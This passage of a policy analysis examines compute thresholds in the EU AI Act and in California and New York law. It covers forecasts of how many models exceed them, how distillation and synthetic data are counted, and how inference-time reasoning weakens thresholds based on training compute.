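Erben and colleagues also forecast how many models would exceed the 10^25 threshold on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their intervals run from 25 models to 2,007. This eighty-fold range is too wide to help anyone decide how many evaluators to hire, and its low end was soon out of date, since Kumar and Manning report about 30 such models in April 2025.

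The forecasts for 10^25 look about right so far. Adding Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to the list of 33 models gives 35 by September 2025, and some of the 22 doubtful models may belong there too. The median forecast for the end of that year was 45. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply 32 new ones during 2026.

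The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP seems to be growing more slowly than forecast. Epoch AI's table, which runs to September 2025, lists three such models: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. A speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 would make it four. That is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 and less than half of Epoch AI's projection. Some of the gap must come from missing data, because the table omits every model without a compute estimate, but the slower growth of the largest training runs probably explains some of it too.

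There seems to be no comparable public count for late 2026. The Commission probably has the best count, because since August 2025 providers have had to notify it of models above 10^25 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning also forecast the effect of a relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run. A threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of that run would include a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with 90% intervals that range from 6 to 35. The medians barely change from year to year, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. The early count is again on the low side, with four such models in Epoch AI's tables for the first nine months of 2025, or six if rough estimates for two of Anthropic's models are included.

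### The proposal to move to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a change the Commission has not adopted. They think the threshold should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that the regulator can examine each one properly. They argue that the 10^25 threshold covers too many, including models of earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk.

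Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort. They accept that it matters when abilities first seen at the frontier come to require less compute, but they want regulators to respond with other tools first. Their main objection is that a lower threshold would cover old models, which is a real problem. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23, the smallest reduction discussed above, would cover DeepMind's Gopher from 2021 and Meta's OPT-175B from 2022, both far weaker than GPT-4. It would also cover many newer models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025. Erben and colleagues mention that a law could exempt models by date of development, but they think this would complicate the rules considerably. Such an exemption would exclude Gopher but leave hundreds of recent models covered.

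The recommended threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't fit the aim of catching the top 10 to 20 models very well. In Epoch AI's table for September 2025, the tenth-largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations and the twentieth about 1.1 × 10^25. A threshold that caught the top 10 to 20 would have been between those two figures, hardly above the existing one. A threshold of 10^26 would have caught only three or four models. That is closer to the situation in December 2023, when the drafters were working and, by Kumar and Manning's count, four models were above 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would also suit the end of 2026 if the forecast of 24 models above it by then is right, which is doubtful given how 2025 went.

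The proposal also assumes that training compute is growing faster than algorithmic efficiency. Erben and colleagues say it is, though they add that the measurements are very uncertain. Their claim holds if efficiency triples each year, but not if it grows tenfold, as some credible estimates suggest. In that case, they say, the threshold might have to be lowered.

They describe another way in which compute thresholds could fail: developers might stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones through post-training that takes little compute. They saw no sign of this when they wrote. GPT-5, which came out within months, is at least a partial example, because it was a leading model that took less training compute than the one before it. It may well have used less than 10^26, which weakens the case for raising the threshold, though one example does not make the threshold useless.

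### Regulators' capacity and society's adaptation

There are two other arguments for raising the threshold, regardless of changes in algorithmic efficiency. One is that a regulator can examine only a limited number of models. The other is that society adapts to capabilities that once seemed dangerous, so former frontier models no longer need monitoring.

The first problem is smaller than the number of models suggests. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Much of the regulator's work, such as reading a company's safety framework or checking its security, concerns the developer, and regulators don't have to redo it from scratch for each model. Successive models from one company also tend to be similar enough that evaluators can reuse their tests. But if the forecasts are right, even twelve developers will produce more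 models than a small office can evaluate in depth.

Capacity also depends partly on budget. Kumar and Manning say governments can either narrow the scope of the rules, or hire more staff and impose fewer requirements on less risky models. A backlog shows that the regulator has too few staff, but it isn't evidence of whether the models awaiting review are safe.

Society's adaptation to a capability is a better reason for raising a threshold because it bears on risk, provided the adaptation has really happened. A bank can install a patch against a known hacking technique within days, and AI models can help write it. Building defences against a new pathogen takes far longer. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best models with freely downloadable parameters were only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, so society has about that long to prepare before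 anyone can run a comparable model without supervision.

The evidence that society is coping is thin. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Defences may have kept up, but it is also possible that attackers went after companies or had not yet made much use of the new models. The finding also has no bearing on biological risks.

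Erben and colleagues suggest a more direct test. If evaluations of the models above the threshold keep finding minimal risk, the threshold is probably too low and the regulator can raise it. Findings about particular models are a sounder basis for an increase than the length of the queue, but the test only works if the regulator has first evaluated a fair number of the models it proposes to release.

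### Hooker's objection to any fixed number

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute and risk have no stable relationship. If she is right, a regulator who raises or lowers the threshold is replacing one arbitrary number with another.

Later events have mostly supported her factual claims. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute, while Grok 4 used more than any other known model and gained no clear lead. Mertens and colleagues' finding that efficiency varies widely within single companies also supports her claims. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which drew wide attention in January 2025, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations to train and would have fallen below the EU's threshold even without an increase.

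Her objection is strongest against a threshold meant to mark a fixed capability. To lower such a threshold correctly, a regulator has to know how much compute that capability now requires, and the published efficiency estimates differ too much to settle that. The regulator needs much less information for a threshold meant to cover frontier models, only a rough ranking of training runs by size and some confidence that the most capable models are near the top.

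That confidence has weakened but not disappeared. The companies with the largest known runs still include several that make the leading models, and a developer with little compute has rarely been the first to reach a new level of ability. Most of Hooker's examples and the later ones are models that caught up using less compute, or large models that disappointed. A large model that disappoints leads to an unnecessary evaluation, but the regulator would entirely miss a small model that leads the field. So far, the clearest candidates for such a model, including GPT-5, came from companies that regulators were already watching.

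Her argument therefore supports not relying on the number alone, but it gives little reason to leave the threshold where it is, because an unstable relation makes an old threshold less reliable each year.

### Models that a higher threshold would release

The most serious argument against raising the threshold is that it would exempt models that are still dangerous. On Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, 23 of the 33 models have estimates between 10^25 and 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have released all 23 from the presumption of systemic risk. Eight more have no estimate. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. The 23 include GPT-4 and other models that now look old, but also Claude Sonnet 4, which was released only weeks before Epoch AI made the list.

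Whether raising the threshold matters depends on what else the law provides. In the EU, the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, and Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they say the threshold need not be perfect. But raising it would shift work from providers to the Commission. A provider has to come forward if its model is above the threshold, and has to make the case if it believes the model is harmless, whereas the Commission has to find a model below the threshold, gather evidence and make the case for designating it. A regulator that raised the threshold because it was short of staff would spend less staff time on evaluations but need staff to search for models that no longer met the threshold.

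California has no such fallback, so if the state raised its threshold, the law would no longer apply at all to models below the new figure. The state also has less reason to raise it, because only three or four known models were above 10^26 by September 2025.

The worry is less convincing as an argument for leaving the threshold unchanged. A threshold that stays at 10^25 keeps GPT-4 and its contemporaries regulated, while newer models with the same abilities, trained with less compute, fall below it. Anyone who wants the law to cover all models as dangerous as GPT-4 should argue for a much lower threshold and accept that it would cover hundreds of models.

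A legislature could avoid much of this by attaching different duties to different thresholds. Notifying the regulator and reporting basic test results cost a developer little, so a low threshold for those duties would do limited harm even if it covered several hundred models. Full outside evaluations are expensive, and a threshold that rises with the frontier could limit them to the 10 or 20 models that Erben and colleagues have in mind. The AI Act uses the same threshold, 10^25 FLOP, for both notification and evaluation. Separating them would probably require amending the Act, which is much harder than changing the threshold.

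## Defining which training computation counts

A law that sets a compute threshold also has to define which computation counts towards it. Changing that definition can put a model above or below the threshold as easily as changing the number can. Most current models are trained in several stages, and some of the computation that makes them capable takes place in other models.

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 100 billion active parameters on ten trillion tokens. Four trillion of those tokens are synthetic data, which is text written by another model. This "teacher" model has 400 billion active parameters and was trained on 70 trillion tokens. It wrote five trillion tokens for the project, and the developer discarded the worst fifth. After this main training stage, called pre-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on selected examples and applies reinforcement learning,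 in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. These later stages take a fifth of the compute spent on training the model itself.

| What the developer counts | FLOP added | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | Below the EU and California thresholds |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | Below both |
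| Writing the synthetic data | 4 × 10^24 | 1.15 × 10^25 | Above the EU's |
| Training the teacher | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | Above both |

All four rows describe the same model, with the same abilities and the same risks, yet the highest total is 30 times the lowest.

### How distillation works

Distillation starts with a capable teacher model and a large set of questions. The teacher answers each question, often many times, and writes out its reasoning. The developer then filters the answers, for example by checking mathematical results against known solutions or by having another model grade them. The developer trains the student model on the remaining answers, just as it would on human text.

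A developer that controls the teacher can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, known as "soft labels", as well as on its finished text. If the teacher gives one word a 60% chance and another 30%, the student learns that both would fit, which it could not learn from a single sentence. Outsiders who only buy access to a model usually see few or none of these probabilities and have to work from its text.

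The student needs so little compute because the teacher has already searched for solutions. Reinforcement learning on hard problems produces many failed attempts for each success, but a student can train on just the successes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, demonstrated this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by an R1 model, and the resulting student solved 73% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, the model solved 47%.

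Alibaba used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning it on DeepSeek's examples added only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth as much, even assuming an average of 10,000 tokens per example and two passes through the data.

Erben and colleagues cite a similar result for much smaller models. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a standard set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, and used about 2% as much compute as the model's original training. A score of 80% had previously required around 34 billion parameters. They add that small models still seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones across subjects. A student model is therefore likely to be strongest in the subjects its developer asked the teacher model about, which limits the danger only if those subjects are harmless.

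### How far small and open models lag behind

*Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that models able to run on a single high-end gaming chip matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a chip has room for a few tens of billions of parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which fits, has about 32 billion and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. So by 2025, models below the EU's threshold were reaching the previous year's frontier, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, but that estimate doesn't measure training compute, and open-weight models can be very large.

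Neither estimate distinguishes between gains from distillation and gains from developers' own improved methods. A regulator can use the lag to see how soon an ability spreads beyond the companies it supervises, but not to tell which accounting rule would have covered the models through which the ability spread.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, for outsiders to check its training compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the usual six operations per active parameter and token, that gives

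6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

a third of the EU's threshold.

The hardware figures are compatible with this, but an outsider relying on them could have greatly overestimated the total. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800 chips, so each chip performed about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 17% of its rated speed in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used for much of the work. An outsider who assumed a more typical 40% would have estimated 7.6 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the true figure, though still below 10^25.

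R1, released a month later, is V3 with much more post-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that the additional post-training made up roughly 20% of R1's total compute, bringing the total to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. They say they probably would not have foreseen such a large share a year earlier. Under any rule that excludes other companies' models, R1 would still have been well below the EU's threshold.

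A rule that counted the compute used to train other models whose answers appear in web data would have been impossible to apply. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek said that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. Nobody could work out how much of OpenAI's training compute to add for pages like these.

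DeepSeek was not alone in staying below 10^25 FLOP, although some of its competitors exceeded it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The DeepSeek model that Scher chose as the baseline for his December 2025 prediction used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used more than 10^25 FLOP.

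### What the EU counts

A recital in the AI Act's preamble says that cumulative training compute includes compute used in activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

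Providers have to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. Providers may leave out the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. They may also leave out the compute used to train a distillation teacher or auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Evaluations, failed experiments and exploratory research don't count either, even when the researchers learned from them.

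The model in the opening example would total 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP under these rules and face the heavier duties. If the teacher's five trillion tokens had been public, the total would be 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk would not apply. Publishing the tokens would help other developers, but it would not change the model's capabilities.

Providers that build on existing parameters must add the compute used to produce them. On a literal reading, a provider must count all of the teacher's training compute for a student model that begins as a cut-down copy of the teacher, but none of it for a student trained from scratch on the teacher's text. The two students could end up with much the same abilities.

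The guidelines also leave open whether a company's own distilled student is legally the same model as its teacher. The Commission treats all later development by the same provider after the large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle, but it gives distillation as an example of a process that makes a model's boundaries hard to draw. If the two are the same model, the student would share its teacher's classification, even if the company kept the large teacher out of the EU and sold the student there, as in Harned's hypothetical. But the annex would then have little reason to exempt the teacher's training compute, so a provider could reasonably argue that the student is a separate model.

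The EU's two compute figures also use different counts. The 10^23 FLOP criterion, which helps identify general-purpose models, includes only compute that directly updates the parameters. Providers use the broader count to assess whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. They have to keep monitoring that total throughout the model's life, so further training after release can push a model over the threshold.

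### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most European companies that work with AI models adapt existing ones. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that small modifications should not bring all the obligations. Under the guidelines, a company therefore counts as the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Its documentation and copyright duties then cover only the modification. If the original posed systemic risk, however, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the company takes on the heavier duties.

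The Commission's consultation draft of spring 2025 used fixed amounts of a third of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*. The Commission later changed to a fraction of the original model's compute because the same modification, with the same data, takes more operations on a larger model. A fixed amount would therefore have been stricter for companies that adapt large models.

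The fixed figures still apply as a fallback for companies that don't know and can't estimate the original model's compute, and the lower figure is now a third of 10^23 FLOP. A company that modifies a model the size of Grok 4 and knows its compute, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much.

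If a different company had made R1 from V3, the extra training would not have met the one-third criterion, because it took about a quarter as much compute as V3 itself. Yet that training turned an ordinary chatbot model into a leading reasoning model. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model fell even further short of one-third.

There also seems to be a gap just under 10^25 FLOP. If a company takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24, the result has cumulative compute of 1.05 × 10^25. But the addition is only 31% of the original, below the one-third threshold, so the company doesn't become the provider, and the original developer had no part in the change. The Commission calls its criterion indicative and could still look at such a case individually. It also accepts that few modifications may reach a third now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

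### California and New York

California's SB 53 has a shorter definition. According to Orrick, developers count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. A model with 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training would start below the threshold. If its developer then devoted a fifth of the total compute to reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did, the total would reach about 1.06 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model.

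New York originally went further by covering some distilled models in the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The bill defined distillation as supervised training in which a larger model, or its output, helps produce a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

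Hochul signed an amended version of the act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that it removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million test. The remaining definition is nearly identical to California's, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the distillation clause never applied to anyone.

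The clause would probably have applied to few models anyway. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and by the end of 2025 outsiders knew of only a handful of possible teachers trained with at least that much compute. The student in the opening example would have been just inside the clause, because 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $5.3 million at the same prices. A student like DeepSeek's distilled Qwen would have been outside it, because even its full training, including Alibaba's, would have cost only about $2.5 million. As chip prices fell, the clause would have excluded larger students each year.

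One strength of the clause was that it treated a qualifying student model as a frontier model itself. If each student cost enough to qualify, a company could not have avoided the law by distilling in two steps.

A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably has no duties under New York's amended act. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), limits the term "frontier developer" to those who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them. Neither New York's nor California's definition mentions synthetic data or teacher models. New York's financial regulator might use its broad rulemaking power under the act to clarify this, but California's law gives its agency no similar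 power.

### Counting by default

Erben and colleagues looked for a definition that would not need rewriting each time training methods change. They propose that developers count all computation by default, and exclude a technique's computation only if it neither directly updates the final model's parameters nor creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, shows why the second question matters. Choosing one move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Language models can have a similar but smaller gap. If a model writes 16 answers to a problem and the developer trains it on the best two, generating the answers takes nearly three times as many operations as the training.

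Despite its name, the default gives a lower total than the Commission's rule for many distilled models, because it excludes synthetic data that other developers could reuse. In the opening example, the total would be 7.5 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this exclusion conflicts with the Act's recital, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

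The exclusion also depends on a fine distinction between soft labels and synthetic text. Erben and colleagues would count the computation a teacher uses to produce soft labels, because they see these labels as tied to a particular training process. But if the teacher and texts are fixed, a developer can store the soft labels and reuse them to train another student, much like ordinary synthetic text. The same transfer of knowledge could then count or not depending on whether it uses soft labels or text.

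To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out smaller activities that together take less than 20% of the total computation, unless the regulator asks about them. A developer that reported 9.9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as much as 1.24 × 10^25. More importantly, the post-training that turned V3 into R1 was about 20% of the total, at the cut-off. Much smaller stages can also matter. In one open model with 405 billion parameters, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 using about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one 80,000th of the total. The proposal therefore depends on the regulator's right to ask for details, which helps only if the regulator knows what to ask about.

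Some accounting problems have no good answer under any definition. UltraFeedback, a collection of graded answers for training, came from 17 models, including many closed ones whose developers never disclosed their compute. Even with full records, nobody knows how to convert an improvement that came from another model into a number of operations. Filtering complicates the count because one useful example may have taken ten attempts or a hundred. Erben and colleagues warn against treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it, since both gain the same benefit.

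Combined models raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving 10^25 FLOP, although they admit that this could let developers hide compute. The Commission's rule seems to require the sum, 10^26 FLOP. Counting the sum makes evasion harder, but it could discourage developers from merging models even when the result is hardly more capable than its parts.

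### Which rules regulators can apply

The table compares the main rules. "Unclear" means that the statute does not mention the item.

| Computation | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California and amended New York law | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, but may fall under the 20% exemption |
| Writing synthetic data | Yes, unless the data is public | Unclear | No, if other developers could reuse it |
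| Training the teacher | No | Unclear | No |
| Training reward models | No | Unclear | Only if they train together with the main model |
| Merging existing models | Yes, all of them | Unclear | Shared parts once, the rest added |
| Failed experiments | No | Unclear | No |

The compute used to update the model itself is the easiest to measure, since the developer has the logs. A rule that counts only this compute, as the American laws may do, is easy to apply, but developers can easily work around it. A developer can run the compute-intensive reinforcement learning on a separate model, collect its successful answers and fine-tune the released model on them. Most of the compute is then missing from the released model's total, although the model's abilities come from that reinforcement learning.

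The Commission's treatment of private synthetic data closes part of this gap. A company that generates its own data can estimate the compute fairly well from the number of tokens and the size of the teacher model. A buyer needs the seller's records, including how much data the seller discarded, and a company that generates data with a closed commercial model doesn't know the model's size. The rule therefore works best for the large companies it mainly concerns. The exemption for public data is harder to defend when a provider publishes data it generated for its own model. The provider knows exactly where that data came from and how much compute it took, so the Commission's reason for the exemption does not apply.

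Adding the teacher's training compute would close the rest of the gap, but it would cover too many models. A university that trained a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would have to report more than 10^26 operations. Much of this reuse is harmless, and developers use it to make models small enough to run on a phone. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that policymakers should regulate harmful conduct rather than the underlying technique. It is writing about foreign companies that copy American models, but its argument applies here too, because counting the teacher's compute would impose duties on a small model's developer based on how the model was trained, regardless of what it can do.

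Under a better rule, developers would name their teacher models and report roughly how much data each supplied, without converting the amount into operations. Developers who bought the data could usually provide this information, and a regulator could use it to choose which small models to test. New York's abandoned clause was a similar idea, based on whether the student model matched its teacher's abilities, but its minimum cost would have excluded the cheapest cases.

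The EU can adjust its definition more easily than its threshold. The Commission describes its list of exemptions as open to change and can revise the guidelines without amending the Act. It could, for instance, start counting the compute used to generate synthetic data that a provider publishes itself. But the guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Excluding all private synthetic data from the count would also be hard to reconcile with the recital.

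## Allowing for reasoning at inference time

The EU, California and New York compare a model's training compute with their thresholds, but even a perfect count of training compute excludes the computation used to run the finished model. A model can do better on a hard question if its user lets it compute for longer, so two people can get quite different abilities from the same model.

### How a finished model gains from more computation

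DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much extra computation at inference time can improve performance. According to Ord (2025), *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the fully trained network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without searching ahead, about the level of a human professional. When it searched through possible continuations before each move, its rating was 5,185, far above any human player.

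One way a language model can use extra computation is to write a longer chain of reasoning, in which it breaks the problem into steps, detects mistakes and tries again. This helps up to a point, but each added step can introduce an error, and very long chains sometimes give worse answers than shorter ones.

A model can also make many separate attempts. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, work out the consequences. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is

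1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try has a 5% chance of being correct, 45 tries give a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. Someone still has to identify it, which is easy for a computer program that can be tested and hard for an essay. Without a way to check, the user can take the most common answer, but this only helps if the model is right often enough. With two possible answers, the most common one across many tries is almost always right if the model picks correctly 60% of the time, and almost always wrong if it does so 40% of the time.

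Finally, several copies of a model can work as a team, with one dividing up a task, others doing the pieces and another checking the results. The team's ability depends partly on the software that assigns the work and gives the agents tools and memory. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues don't offer a simple formula for teams, because how well agents collaborate depends on their training as well as on the computation they use.

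### Teaching a model to reason is training

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on a mathematics test. One showed the score rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other with the time the trained model spent on each problem. People often call both effects "inference scaling", but only the second falls outside a threshold based on training compute.

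Reinforcement learning counts as training because it happens before release, although much of it consists of inference. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a run that trained a 32-billion-parameter model on computers around the world. Generating the attempts the model learned from took about four times as much compute as updating its parameters. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used for both.

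Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, worried that reasoning models would escape the AI Act unless regulators read the phrase "cumulative compute" quite broadly. The guidelines, which came out later, have dealt with that part of the problem. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, and all of it counts under the guidelines.

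### How much training compute inference can replace

In 2023, before the first reasoning models, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson's *Trading off Compute in Training and Inference* examined five techniques for trading one kind of compute for the other, including repeated attempts, chains of reasoning and the kind of search that AlphaGo Zero used. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can cut training or inference compute by about a factor of ten if the other increases by somewhat more than a factor of ten. With DeepMind's programming model AlphaCode, for example, repeated attempts could replace a tenfold increase in training compute but required about 30 times as much inference compute.

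They thought that combining techniques could save two or three orders of magnitude at most, because many techniques work in similar ways, so their benefits overlap. The range was much wider for tasks whose answers a computer can check with little computation and where failed attempts do no harm. For these tasks, a million times more inference might replace a thousandfold increase in training. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, but named hacking and chip design as possible examples. A regulator concerned about cyberattacks therefore has more reason to worry about inference than one concerned about persuasion, where nobody can check automatically whether an attempt worked.

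Ruiloba Portilla (2026) provides a newer measurement in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He grouped public test results by the model's training compute and the number of tokens it generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

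He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two token counts he gives differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures look close to the 2023 rule of thumb, but he counts tokens, and a smaller model uses less computation per token. If both models had the number of parameters that makes best use of their training compute, the smaller one would have about a third as many as the larger. Generating 14 times as many tokens would then take only 4.5 times as much computation, so replacing training compute with inference compute would take less inference compute than Villalobos and Atkinson expected.

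A more awkward weakness of the measurement is that each of his curves joins results from different models, and the models that write very long answers are mostly reasoning models. Some of the apparent gain from extra tokens must therefore come from the reinforcement learning that taught these models to use them. His comparison of two open models from OpenAI avoids this problem because it runs each model at low and high reasoning effort. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. He suggests that longer reasoning helps small models catch up mainly on easier tasks. If that holds generally, it is good news for thresholds,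 because regulators tend to worry about abilities that involve difficult tasks.

### What the extra reasoning costs

The table converts the GPQA-Diamond result into a cost per answer. The test has 198 questions, so if each model answered every question once, the smaller one used about 8,100 tokens per question and the larger one about 560. The table assumes models of the most efficient size for their training compute, two operations per parameter for each token, and H100 chips at Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 an hour. It also assumes that the chips run at 10% of their peak speed, because they usually run much slower relative to that peak when generating text than in training.

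| | Below the EU threshold | At the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Cost of training compute | $0.7 million | $7 million |
| Parameters | 91 billion | 289 billion |
| Tokens per question | 8,100 | 560 |
| Computation per question | 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP |
| Cost per answer | 0.75 cents | 0.16 cents |

Someone with a thousand questions would pay about $7.50 with the smaller model and $1.60 with the larger one, so the extra cost is no obstacle. A company that answers a billion questions a day would pay almost $6 million a day more with the smaller model. If it trained the larger one instead, it would recover the additional $6.3 million of training cost in just over a day. Companies that run widely used services are therefore under commercial pressure to train more, while small-scale users can rely on inference.

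Cost starts to matter for larger gaps. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27 FLOP. At the prices above, an ordinary 1,000-token answer from the smaller model costs about a tenth of a cent, so an answer with 10,000 times more inference would cost about $9. That is too expensive for a mass-market chatbot, but a criminal group with ten hard questions would pay only about $90. Ord points out that people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons may need good performance on only a few tasks.

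Such prices fall over time. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index falls by a median factor of 73 a year. The estimate is shaky, since weighting the trends by their precision gives a factor of 32,000, or 27 if he leaves out a series that starts with the very expensive o1. Even the lowest of these rates would cut the price of a $9 answer to about 30 cents within a year.

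Even as prices fall, the limited supply of chips prevents everyone from using heavy inference at once. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In November, Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Such a shortage limits mass use but hardly affects someone who needs only a few expensive answers.

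### How far inference weakens a threshold

Ord was more pessimistic when he first published his analysis in February 2025, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of regulating by training compute. In the GovAI report that October, he said only that inference complicated the approach. He now stressed that models with large training runs also benefit from inference, so the most capable models would probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. He still thought that OpenAI's deep research, a tool built on its o3 model, may outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while staying below that figure itself.

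The February version also offers a rule for converting one kind of compute into the other:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

In Ord's example, four orders of magnitude of inference compute add 2.8 to the model's 24 orders of magnitude of training compute, giving 26.8, which he rounds to 27. At that rate, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude of inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla reports the same rate, but he disagrees with Ord about how far developers can go in substituting inference for training, and presents his results as a partial rebuttal.

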